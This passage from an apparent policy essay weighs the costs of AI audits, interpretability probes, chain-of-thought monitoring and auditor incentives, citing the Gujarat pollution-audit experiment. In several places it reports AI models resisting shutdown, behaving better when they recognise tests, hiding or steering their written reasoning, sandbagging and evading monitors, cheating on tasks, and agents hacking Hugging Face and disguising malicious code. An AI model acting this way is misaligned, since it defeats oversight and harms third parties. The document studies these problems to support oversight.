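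The main expense may be dealing with false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags about 10,100, of which only 90 are harmful. A developer couldn't reasonably block users on that evidence, but it could have a language model read the flagged requests at 1 cent each, for about $101. Having the model read all million would cost $10,000. If the model makes no mistakes, reading the unflagged requests would catch the ten harmful ones that the probe missed, for an extra $9,900, or about $990 each.

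A probe detects only what its makers thought to label, so no one could have used one to discover the hidden objective in the auditing game without already suspecting something like it. A probe may also fail on requests that differ from its training examples, and people who want to misuse a model will try unusual wording.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in requests unlike the training examples. They were testing the idea that a classifier that relies on a few recognisable features might cope better with unfamiliar requests than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

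A separate study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed promising for spotting poor data and misleading correlations, but the researchers then got similar results without them.

Detecting harmful intent was perhaps an unfavourable test for sparse autoencoders, because researchers can label examples of it in advance. Autoencoders should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team calls them a powerful tool for discovery but recommends building a dataset when there is something specific to study. AuditBench casts some doubt on their value for discovery, because they rarely helped its agent find an unknown behaviour. However, the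 agent saw features from only 50 generic prompts, and an expert who could choose the prompts might learn more.

The Google DeepMind team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts with a concrete task that resembles a real safety problem, tries the simplest methods first and adds complexity only when they fail. It regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how much accuracy a useful tool would need.

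One of the team's own investigations shows how much a simple method can achieve. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to human control. Internal methods would have taken a lot of resources on such a large model, so the researchers first read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This answered their question, so they did not go on to use internal methods.

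Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will steer researchers away from important discoveries. One replied to the post that it is nearly impossible to predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to describe the effects of their theories before inventing them. Others answered that most progress comes from gradual improvement. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability researchers have to compete with black-box methods while also doing the extra work of studying internals, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. Its example is natural language autoencoders, which can output a plausible but made-up account of what the model was computing, and nobody can trace which part of the activation the account came from.

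The Google DeepMind team concedes some of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs, but accept that some researchers should pursue it. They think interpretability already attracts too much of it because researchers enjoy it. They recommend pausing to review an exploratory project after about two weeks, which seems a short time for basic science.

Whether it is fair to judge interpretability against black-box methods today depends on what the money is for. A research funder may reasonably support work that currently performs worse than simple methods, because early versions of useful tools often do. The comparison is fair for someone who must decide whether a model is safe to release next month, because they need evidence now and any money they spend studying the model's internals is unavailable for questioning the model.

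### Internal evidence in system cards

Interpretability had its clearest practical success in a case where existing tests had stopped working. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this happened largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

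Anthropic's researchers responded with steering. Researchers usually do this by recording a model's activations on pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracting one set from the other, which gives a direction associated with the difference. They can then remove some of that direction from the model's activity as it runs. When Anthropic did this with the direction associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

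The true rate in ordinary use could be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. It could also be lower, because steering can itself cause odd behaviour, as the false confessions in AuditBench show. Still, the result gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, which more tests of the same kind could not have done.

Black-box methods can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and used another model to simulate the responses of the software tools. When a judge model was given a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The possibility of a test still came up in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of the tasks.

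Anthropic has since made internal evidence a regular part of its system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has sections on suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, estimating how often it recognises a test without saying so in writing, and comparing internals between models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

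In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal while its internal activity represented them as transgressive. This finding is useful for choosing a remedy. Google DeepMind researchers could fix Gemini's behaviour with a clearer instruction because the model was confused. If a model already represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway, a clearer instruction is less likely to be enough.

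None of these findings is known to have stopped a release. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after learning that its tests had been misleading. Suppressing Opus 4.7's recognition that it was being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than the same intervention had in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the problem, according to AllThings.How. Internal evidence has therefore changed how Anthropic interprets some of its tests more than what it does with its models. Releasing the model may have been the right decision in each case, since a modest rise in bad behaviour under artificial conditions is a weak reason to withhold a product.

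Internal evidence that only confirms a conclusion can still be useful if it comes from an independent source. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that many of Anthropic's evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low risk. If the earlier assessment missed a fault, the comparison may miss it too. Evidence from the model's internals could reveal such an error, though less reliably if another Claude model has to interpret it.

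### When written reasoning reveals less

The argument for internal methods becomes stronger if cheaper checks get worse, and chain-of-thought monitoring has. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers have a second model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less than that of earlier models. Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Astra can also do much more than its predecessors without writing out any reasoning.

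Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave several models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, and compared reasoning chains of similar length. Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Asked in one test to answer a history question while thinking about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

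OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said one option is activation monitoring, which means watching a model's internal activity as it runs, for example with probes. He also suggested extending the monitoring of written reasoning and getting models to write more of it.

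An internal method can become more valuable when other checks get worse, even if it does not improve. Suppose that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 80% of misbehaviour, and that an activation monitor independently catches 30%. Together they catch 86%, so the activation monitor adds six percentage points. If the first monitor's rate falls to 40%, together they catch 58%, and the activation monitor adds 18 points.

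However, developers can also watch what a model does. In one evaluation, OpenAI told Astra to complete a coding task while secretly sabotaging the company's systems, for instance by disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor that was given only its reasoning. When a sensitive monitor was also given its actions, the rate of successful evasion was close to zero, though that monitor was allowed many false alarms. OpenAI's everyday system, which has to decide when to page the security team, did less well. An activation monitor may therefore add little for sabotage that leaves a trace in the actions.

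Interpretability could add more where a model's actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly in a test of dangerous abilities, its answers look the same whether it can't do better or is holding back. OpenAI found that Astra could hold back on request without alerting monitors designed to detect this.

Knowing whether a model has recognised a test is similarly difficult. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. But this check misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so in writing, and these are likely to become more common as models write less. Anthropic's steering method doesn't depend on what the model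 writes, so it could help in these cases.

Internal methods may still fail on the models where they are most needed. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, more of the evidence must lie in its internal activity, but auditors may still be unable to read it. In AuditBench, the internal tools stopped helping on the models trained most strongly against confessing, whose words an auditor can trust least. Those models are small and artificial compared with Astra, so the result is more a warning that internal tools could fail on models like Astra than a prediction that they will.

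How long the problem will last depends on its cause, which OpenAI hasn't established. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't make Astra's reasoning more controllable. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts OpenAI's claim that the loss is mostly unrelated to recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model repeat internal computation before it writes the next token. If training caused the change, OpenAI may be able to reverse it in the next model, and reading the model's written reasoning would remain an easier check than interpretability. If the architecture caused it, the loss may be a tradeoff for a more capable design, which competitors would have reason to copy.

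OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its behavioural tests suggested that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. The company treats activation monitoring as a research topic. It says it will not accept further losses in monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

OpenAI already has much of what it would need to test activation monitoring. In the sabotage evaluation, software records whether Astra completed the hidden task, so the company knows which successful sabotage runs each monitor missed. It could report how many of those runs a probe catches and how many honest runs the probe flags by mistake. It would have to design the test carefully, because Astra was told to commit the sabotage, and a probe might learn to detect that instruction rather than the sabotage itself.

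## What does an external audit cost?

OpenAI could run that test itself and publish the results, but outsiders would have to trust them unless an external auditor checked. Frontier auditors don't appear to publish representative prices, so the cost of such an audit is hard to estimate. Brundage and colleagues give estimates "with very high uncertainty", from about $300,000 for a short audit of one system to several million dollars a year for continuous oversight of a whole company. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so these are informed guesses.

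Prices are easier to find for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Elevate's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost Breakdown* puts the total at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and says that most organisations spend two to three times the audit fee on implementation work. Elevate is a vendor, and a certificate for good management doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The ratio still suggests that the audit fee may be the smaller part of the cost.

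### What the money pays for

Labour is the most obvious expense. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that up to a dozen auditors may have to gather evidence on a single threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says there is still a shortage of people who can both test models rigorously and understand a field such as biosecurity. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let six people from Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, work inside the company for four months. At an assumed $20,000 per person per month, including overheads, their labour would cost $480,000.

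Auditors also need tests and enough computing power to run the model and analyse what it did. These costs depend so much on the question the auditors are trying to answer that a later comparison of real cases is more useful than an average.

Security is easier to overlook. An auditor with access to unreleased models is a target for anyone who wants to steal that access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. METR (2026) reported that in March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to reveal the theft, and METR's staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for a way in. METR had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs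 in a database that an outsider could have reached, but it found no sign that the attackers had reached it.

METR has since hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from consultants. An auditor has to pay for most of this whether it does one audit a year or ten. If security costs $1 million a year, it adds $100,000 to each of ten audits but $1 million to a single one. A university group that audits one model occasionally will therefore struggle to compete with a specialist, even if its researchers are just as good.

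An external audit takes up staff time at the audited company. Employees have to find the documents, assemble the data, explain how the company collected it and answer questions. Those who know the answers tend to be working on the next release or on the incident that prompted the audit.

Delay can cost far more than the audit itself. Suppose a new model would add $5 million a day to a developer's profits and an audit delays its release by 20 days. The developer loses $100 million, well over a hundred times the estimated price of a short audit. The developer can avoid most of the delay by letting the auditors start on earlier versions, but then they may spend part of their time on a model that nobody will use.

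An audit can also leak a developer's secrets. If it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a trade secret worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million. Even ordinary access through an API, which lets programmers send requests to a model, can help outsiders copy some of the model's abilities or extract its training data, and deeper access exposes more. A developer that calls an audit too expensive may be thinking mainly of this risk.

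Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor could be sued for far more than its fee over an honest but damaging report. A 1% chance of losing $50 million has an expected cost of $500,000, which might be the whole fee. The auditor would then do best to turn down the most dangerous systems, where an audit is most valuable. They want legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but with limits, so that somebody remains liable for the harm.

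### Why more assurance costs more

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The second requires grey-box access, which is between black-box and white-box access. The auditor can see more than the model's answers, such as the probabilities it gave to different words, but not its weights.

| Level | Main access | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
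|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box use of several versions of one system, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Usually a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, detailed computing records, authority to examine any concern | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
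| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

The cost rises with each level because the auditor relies less on the company's word. Suppose a company says that it tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge and followed its own rules before releasing it. At AAL-1, the auditor runs some tests and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of the release decision and asks staff in different departments what happened. At AAL-3, the auditor observes release decisions while the company is making them and also looks for models that the company hasn't mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor accounts for the chance that the company forged the records.

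Higher-level audits also cover more of the company. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while a less restricted version runs internally with access to the company's code. An accurate AAL-1 audit of the chatbot could still give a misleading picture of the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so an audit that costs $1 million or more gives the public reasonable protection against sloppiness but much less against fraud.

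The estimate for the top two levels looks low to me. Ten auditors at $20,000 a month each would cost $2.4 million a year, excluding computing power, and AAL-3 calls for more than one audit firm, many subcontractors and continuous monitoring.

The top two levels face obstacles besides money. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because an auditor who has checked everything a company provided still doesn't know what it left out. An employee can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. One remedy is to account for all the company's computing power, since training a secret model would use a lot of it, but the accounting would have to be very complete. If a company has a million processors and an auditor can explain what 95% of them did, the other 50,000 could still have trained something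 important.

A second obstacle is that the evidence most likely to convince outsiders is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Cryptography may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, can show that a statement about a model is true without revealing anything else about the model, but the technique is still too inefficient to use at scale. Another approach runs the auditor's secret test on the developer's secret model inside protected hardware, so the auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the test. In 2024 the privacy organisation OpenMined demonstrated this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the demonstration used GPT-2 in place of a frontier model and five rows of a public dataset in place of a confidential test. A later collaboration used a commercial model, Gemini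 2.5 Flash-Lite, but published its method without a score.

The third obstacle is that an audit can go out of date almost at once, so the auditor has to keep watching. The simplest solution is to place auditors inside the company with the same access as an employee, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such access in September 2026, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations.

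These agreements fall short of AAL-3. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed. Such limits protect OpenAI's secrets but can make the audit more expensive. According to thezvi, Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo might therefore need days to confirm from data what an engineer explained in ten minutes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may still report the refusal.

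### When deeper access is worth paying for

More access doesn't always make an audit better. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model approves loans more often for one group than another. With 50 applications from each group and approval rates near 50%, the estimated gap has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.10,

or ten percentage points. With 5,000 applications from each group, it falls to one point. At 1 cent per application, the larger test costs $100, and the auditor doesn't need to see inside the model.

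Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied this trade-off by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had. Each network had one of three tasks: estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, detect when a developer had swapped in the answer to a different question, or tell whether a language model was lying.

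For the gap between groups, more queries and larger auditing networks helped more than deeper access, but access to the model's internal layers was decisive for substituted answers. Access also helped with lies, though most of the benefit came from the first internal layer the researchers revealed, the one nearest the output. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, larger auditing networks still did better, but more access didn't always help.

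Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company can sometimes make up for withholding its model's internals by giving auditors more queries or computing power. That seems right for the loan example, but their results don't include prices. The networks that audited for lies had at most 30,000 parameters, so even the largest would have been very cheap to run, whereas a company might value the secrecy of one internal layer at millions of dollars. The researchers also knew the right answers when they trained the networks, which an auditor of a new model often won't. Auditors should therefore choose their question before negotiating access. Measuring discrimination doesn't justify months of negotiation for white-box access, but an auditor who suspects that the company is faking its answers shouldn't accept more queries as a substitute.

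### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and, unusually, much of what the investigation required.

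The three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in API credits. OpenAI supplied the credits, and METR took no payment. The three had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The credits come to about $300 per transcript. At an assumed $1,500 per person per day, the 18 person-days on site would have cost $27,000. If all three had worked full-time for the four weeks between the agreement and the report, their time would still have cost only about $90,000.

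Computing therefore cost several times as much as the investigators' labour, and that cost alone falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit. The incident was exceptionally large, so most audits will need less computing. But developers now run thousands of agents at once, and an auditor who has to explain what they did will have a similar amount to read. The $400,000 is the value of the credits, which probably cost OpenAI less to provide.

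The investigators had planned to stay for two days. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some they already had. To check how complete the new collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check takes little work and can show whether a company has left much out, provided that the set of messages is itself complete.

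OpenAI's staff also spent a good deal of time on the audit during a busy period. The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and one helped them search 18.8 million other records to confirm that these contained no messages. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the exact time of every action, but it retrieved 20 exact times, which the investigators used to test their own method of estimating the rest.

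The agreed terms limited what the investigation could establish. The investigators and OpenAI settled on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The investigators couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. They could say whether a redaction mattered, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

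The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiment, which was to give the model solvable versions of the hacking test's tasks and see whether it still cheated. The paper that introduced the test estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and Wijk and colleagues think that this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

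The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which was wrong. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, when one of them had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

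Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they couldn't rule it out, and they doubt that they would have noticed. Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which points out that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, its funder and the supplier of its main tool. (Whether it matters who pays is a question for the next section.)

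People could not have read all the transcripts instead. Many ran to several million tokens. If they averaged 3 million, the collection held 3.9 billion, and a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 195,000 hours, or nearly 100 working years. At $100 an hour, that would cost $19.5 million. A model from another company would not have been involved in the incident, but OpenAI would have had to show its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weights model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid both problems, though it might be a weaker reader. For evidence this important, I think it would be worth having a second model read at least a sample of the transcripts and sending any disagreements to a person.

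### What routine testing costs

Most tests cost far less than an investigation. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether models that appear to improve themselves really do, lists all its computing expenses, which came to $3,171 for 48 runs and 5.3 billion generated tokens. Nearly all the money went on generating answers from the models, because one answer per problem isn't enough to separate a real improvement from luck. A typical main experiment used 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems at four stages of training, or about 600,000 answers.

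An auditor of a frontier model would pay much more for the same amount of text. *Phantom Gains* paid about 60 cents per million tokens. In 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, so 5.3 billion tokens would cost about $133,000. An auditor could spend less by taking fewer answers and accepting more uncertainty, or by concentrating on the results that matter most. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. If a model scored 20% on a test where 60% would cause concern, even a fairly large error would not change the decision.

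Reading a test's design costs less than repeating the test, and it can reveal a flaw that repeating the test would not. For example, a biology test meant to measure the ability to make a weapon may instead measure textbook knowledge, and an auditor who repeats it will get the same misleading score. But an auditor who only reads the design won't notice if the developer ran the test incorrectly.

Human baselines often cost more than running the model. To say that a model performs as well as an expert, an auditor has to know how well experts perform. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each task takes an expert eight hours, and two experts attempt each one. At $100 an hour, the baseline costs $160,000. As models improve, the tasks have to get longer. If each takes 40 hours, the baseline costs $800,000.

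An auditor can spread this cost by using the same test on several models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one assessment that drew on internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If four companies split the $160,000 baseline equally, each share would be $40,000. The saving ends when the tasks leak into a model's training data or become too easy, because someone then has to write new ones.

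Auditors can run a well-made test and still learn little about what a model will do in ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings researchers tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that the problem gets worse when tests cover groups of agents instead of single models, because more things can affect the result. Repeating a test makes its score more precise but addresses neither problem. To address them, auditors need more varied tests, which are expensive to design, or evidence from real use, which the company has to provide.

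### What automation can save

Automation has made some parts of auditing cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in benchmarks, and estimates that checking a 500-task benchmark costs $200 to $400, or less than a dollar per task. A check like this could be valuable before running a test as faulty as the one in the Hugging Face incident, though it might not have recognised that those tasks were impossible.

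A person still has to check whether the model is right about the faults. Suppose an expert needs half an hour per task and charges $100 an hour. Checking all 500 tasks by hand would cost $25,000. If the model flags 100 tasks, confirming them costs $5,000. The expert should also check some of the tasks that the model passed, to estimate how many faults it missed, and checking 50 of those costs another $2,500. With $300 for the model, the total is $7,800. Automation saves more than two thirds of the cost of checking by hand, but the expert accounts for 96% of what remains, so even a free model would barely reduce the total.

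Careful study design can save more money than automation. In *Phantom Gains*, pilot runs that cost $2 in total exposed four of the seven ways the measurements could go wrong. The comparisons on which its conclusions depend cost nothing extra because they reused existing results. An auditor who skipped the pilots could have spent over $1,000 on main experiments that produced misleading numbers.

Human checks become much harder when each item is long. As with Lijo's audited drafts, an auditor must find about 300 items in a row correct to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That is manageable for short answers, but transcripts of 3 million tokens would take 150 hours each to read, or 45,000 hours in total, which is more than 20 working years. Wijk and colleagues could check the completeness of their evidence with only 100 items because they sampled single messages. They had no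 comparable way to check GPT-5.6 Sol's account of why the agents acted as they did, because judging one agent's motives fairly might depend on anything in its transcript.

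## Do audits change behaviour, and does it matter who pays for them?

An auditor that finds a serious fault still has to report it, and the client it is reporting on often decides whether to hire it again. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $500,000 in profit from a client over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. An honest report would then cost the auditor an expected $200,000. Suppose it would also lose $2 million in other business if somebody discovered a false report. If it cared only about money, it would tell the truth only when the chance of discovery was above 10%.

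A company can influence an audit even if it doesn't pay the auditor. It can pick a lenient auditor if it makes the choice, or shut out a harsh one if it controls access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also point to personal interests. Assessors who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job there.

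### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The state could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

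In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on 473 plants over two years, working with the state's pollution regulator. According to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, they randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the rest in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

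Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked plants in both systems so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| Result near the end of year two | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
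| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported most readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. They reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The new system reduced the clustering just below the limit but didn't end it.

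Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it had been assigned at random. The new system's incentives are therefore a much more likely explanation than more honest or skilled auditors joining it.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was clear for water pollution (0.30) but too small to distinguish from chance for air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants account for much of the overall effect. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

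Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Accurate audits probably had the most effect on the worst polluters because the regulator was much more likely to penalise them. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

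Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The cost excludes the running expenses of pollution control, and the benefit is based on estimates of harm that may not apply to Gujarat, so the figures show only that the benefit could plausibly exceed the cost.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay and go on inventing readings if nobody checked them. Even with checks, they could still win business through a reputation for leniency if plants chose their own auditors. The results also cover only two years, and over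 a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they check.

### What may not carry over to AI

The experiment shows that auditors who routinely falsify reports can become mostly accurate when their income no longer depends on the client's approval and somebody checks their work. The same should be true of any auditor who responds to financial incentives, but these changes relied on features of pollution auditing that AI auditing lacks.

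Most importantly, there was a reliable way to measure pollution. A college could return to the same outlet ten days later and repeat the standard procedure. AI evaluations can lack such a measure. In June 2026 METR estimated the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as robust.

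Two honest auditors could therefore publish results from the same runs that differ by a factor of more than 20. Paying them to agree would reward them for adopting the same convention, which might be the wrong one. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors also differ in their assumptions about threats, their scoring rules and their criteria for passing, and often don't state the pass mark.

There are also too few AI auditors for random assignment to work well. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited plants of broadly similar kinds. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations assessing frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time employees in total, and many of these organisations specialise. Random assignment might send SecureBio, which studies biological risks, to look for deception. A regulator could instead choose from the auditors qualified for each question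 and keep them in place for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest such long appointments for fields where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

Even under the new system, Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI model that recognises a test could likewise behave differently during it than in ordinary use, and changing who pays the auditor would not prevent that.

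### Evidence from finance

Financial audit has a longer record, but the evidence on whether it matters who pays is weaker, because almost nobody has tried an alternative to having companies pay their own auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored problems rather than upset a valuable client.

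The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of listed companies under a new supervisory body and limited the other services they could sell to those companies. The companies still paid for their own audits. Three former chairmen of the country's securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

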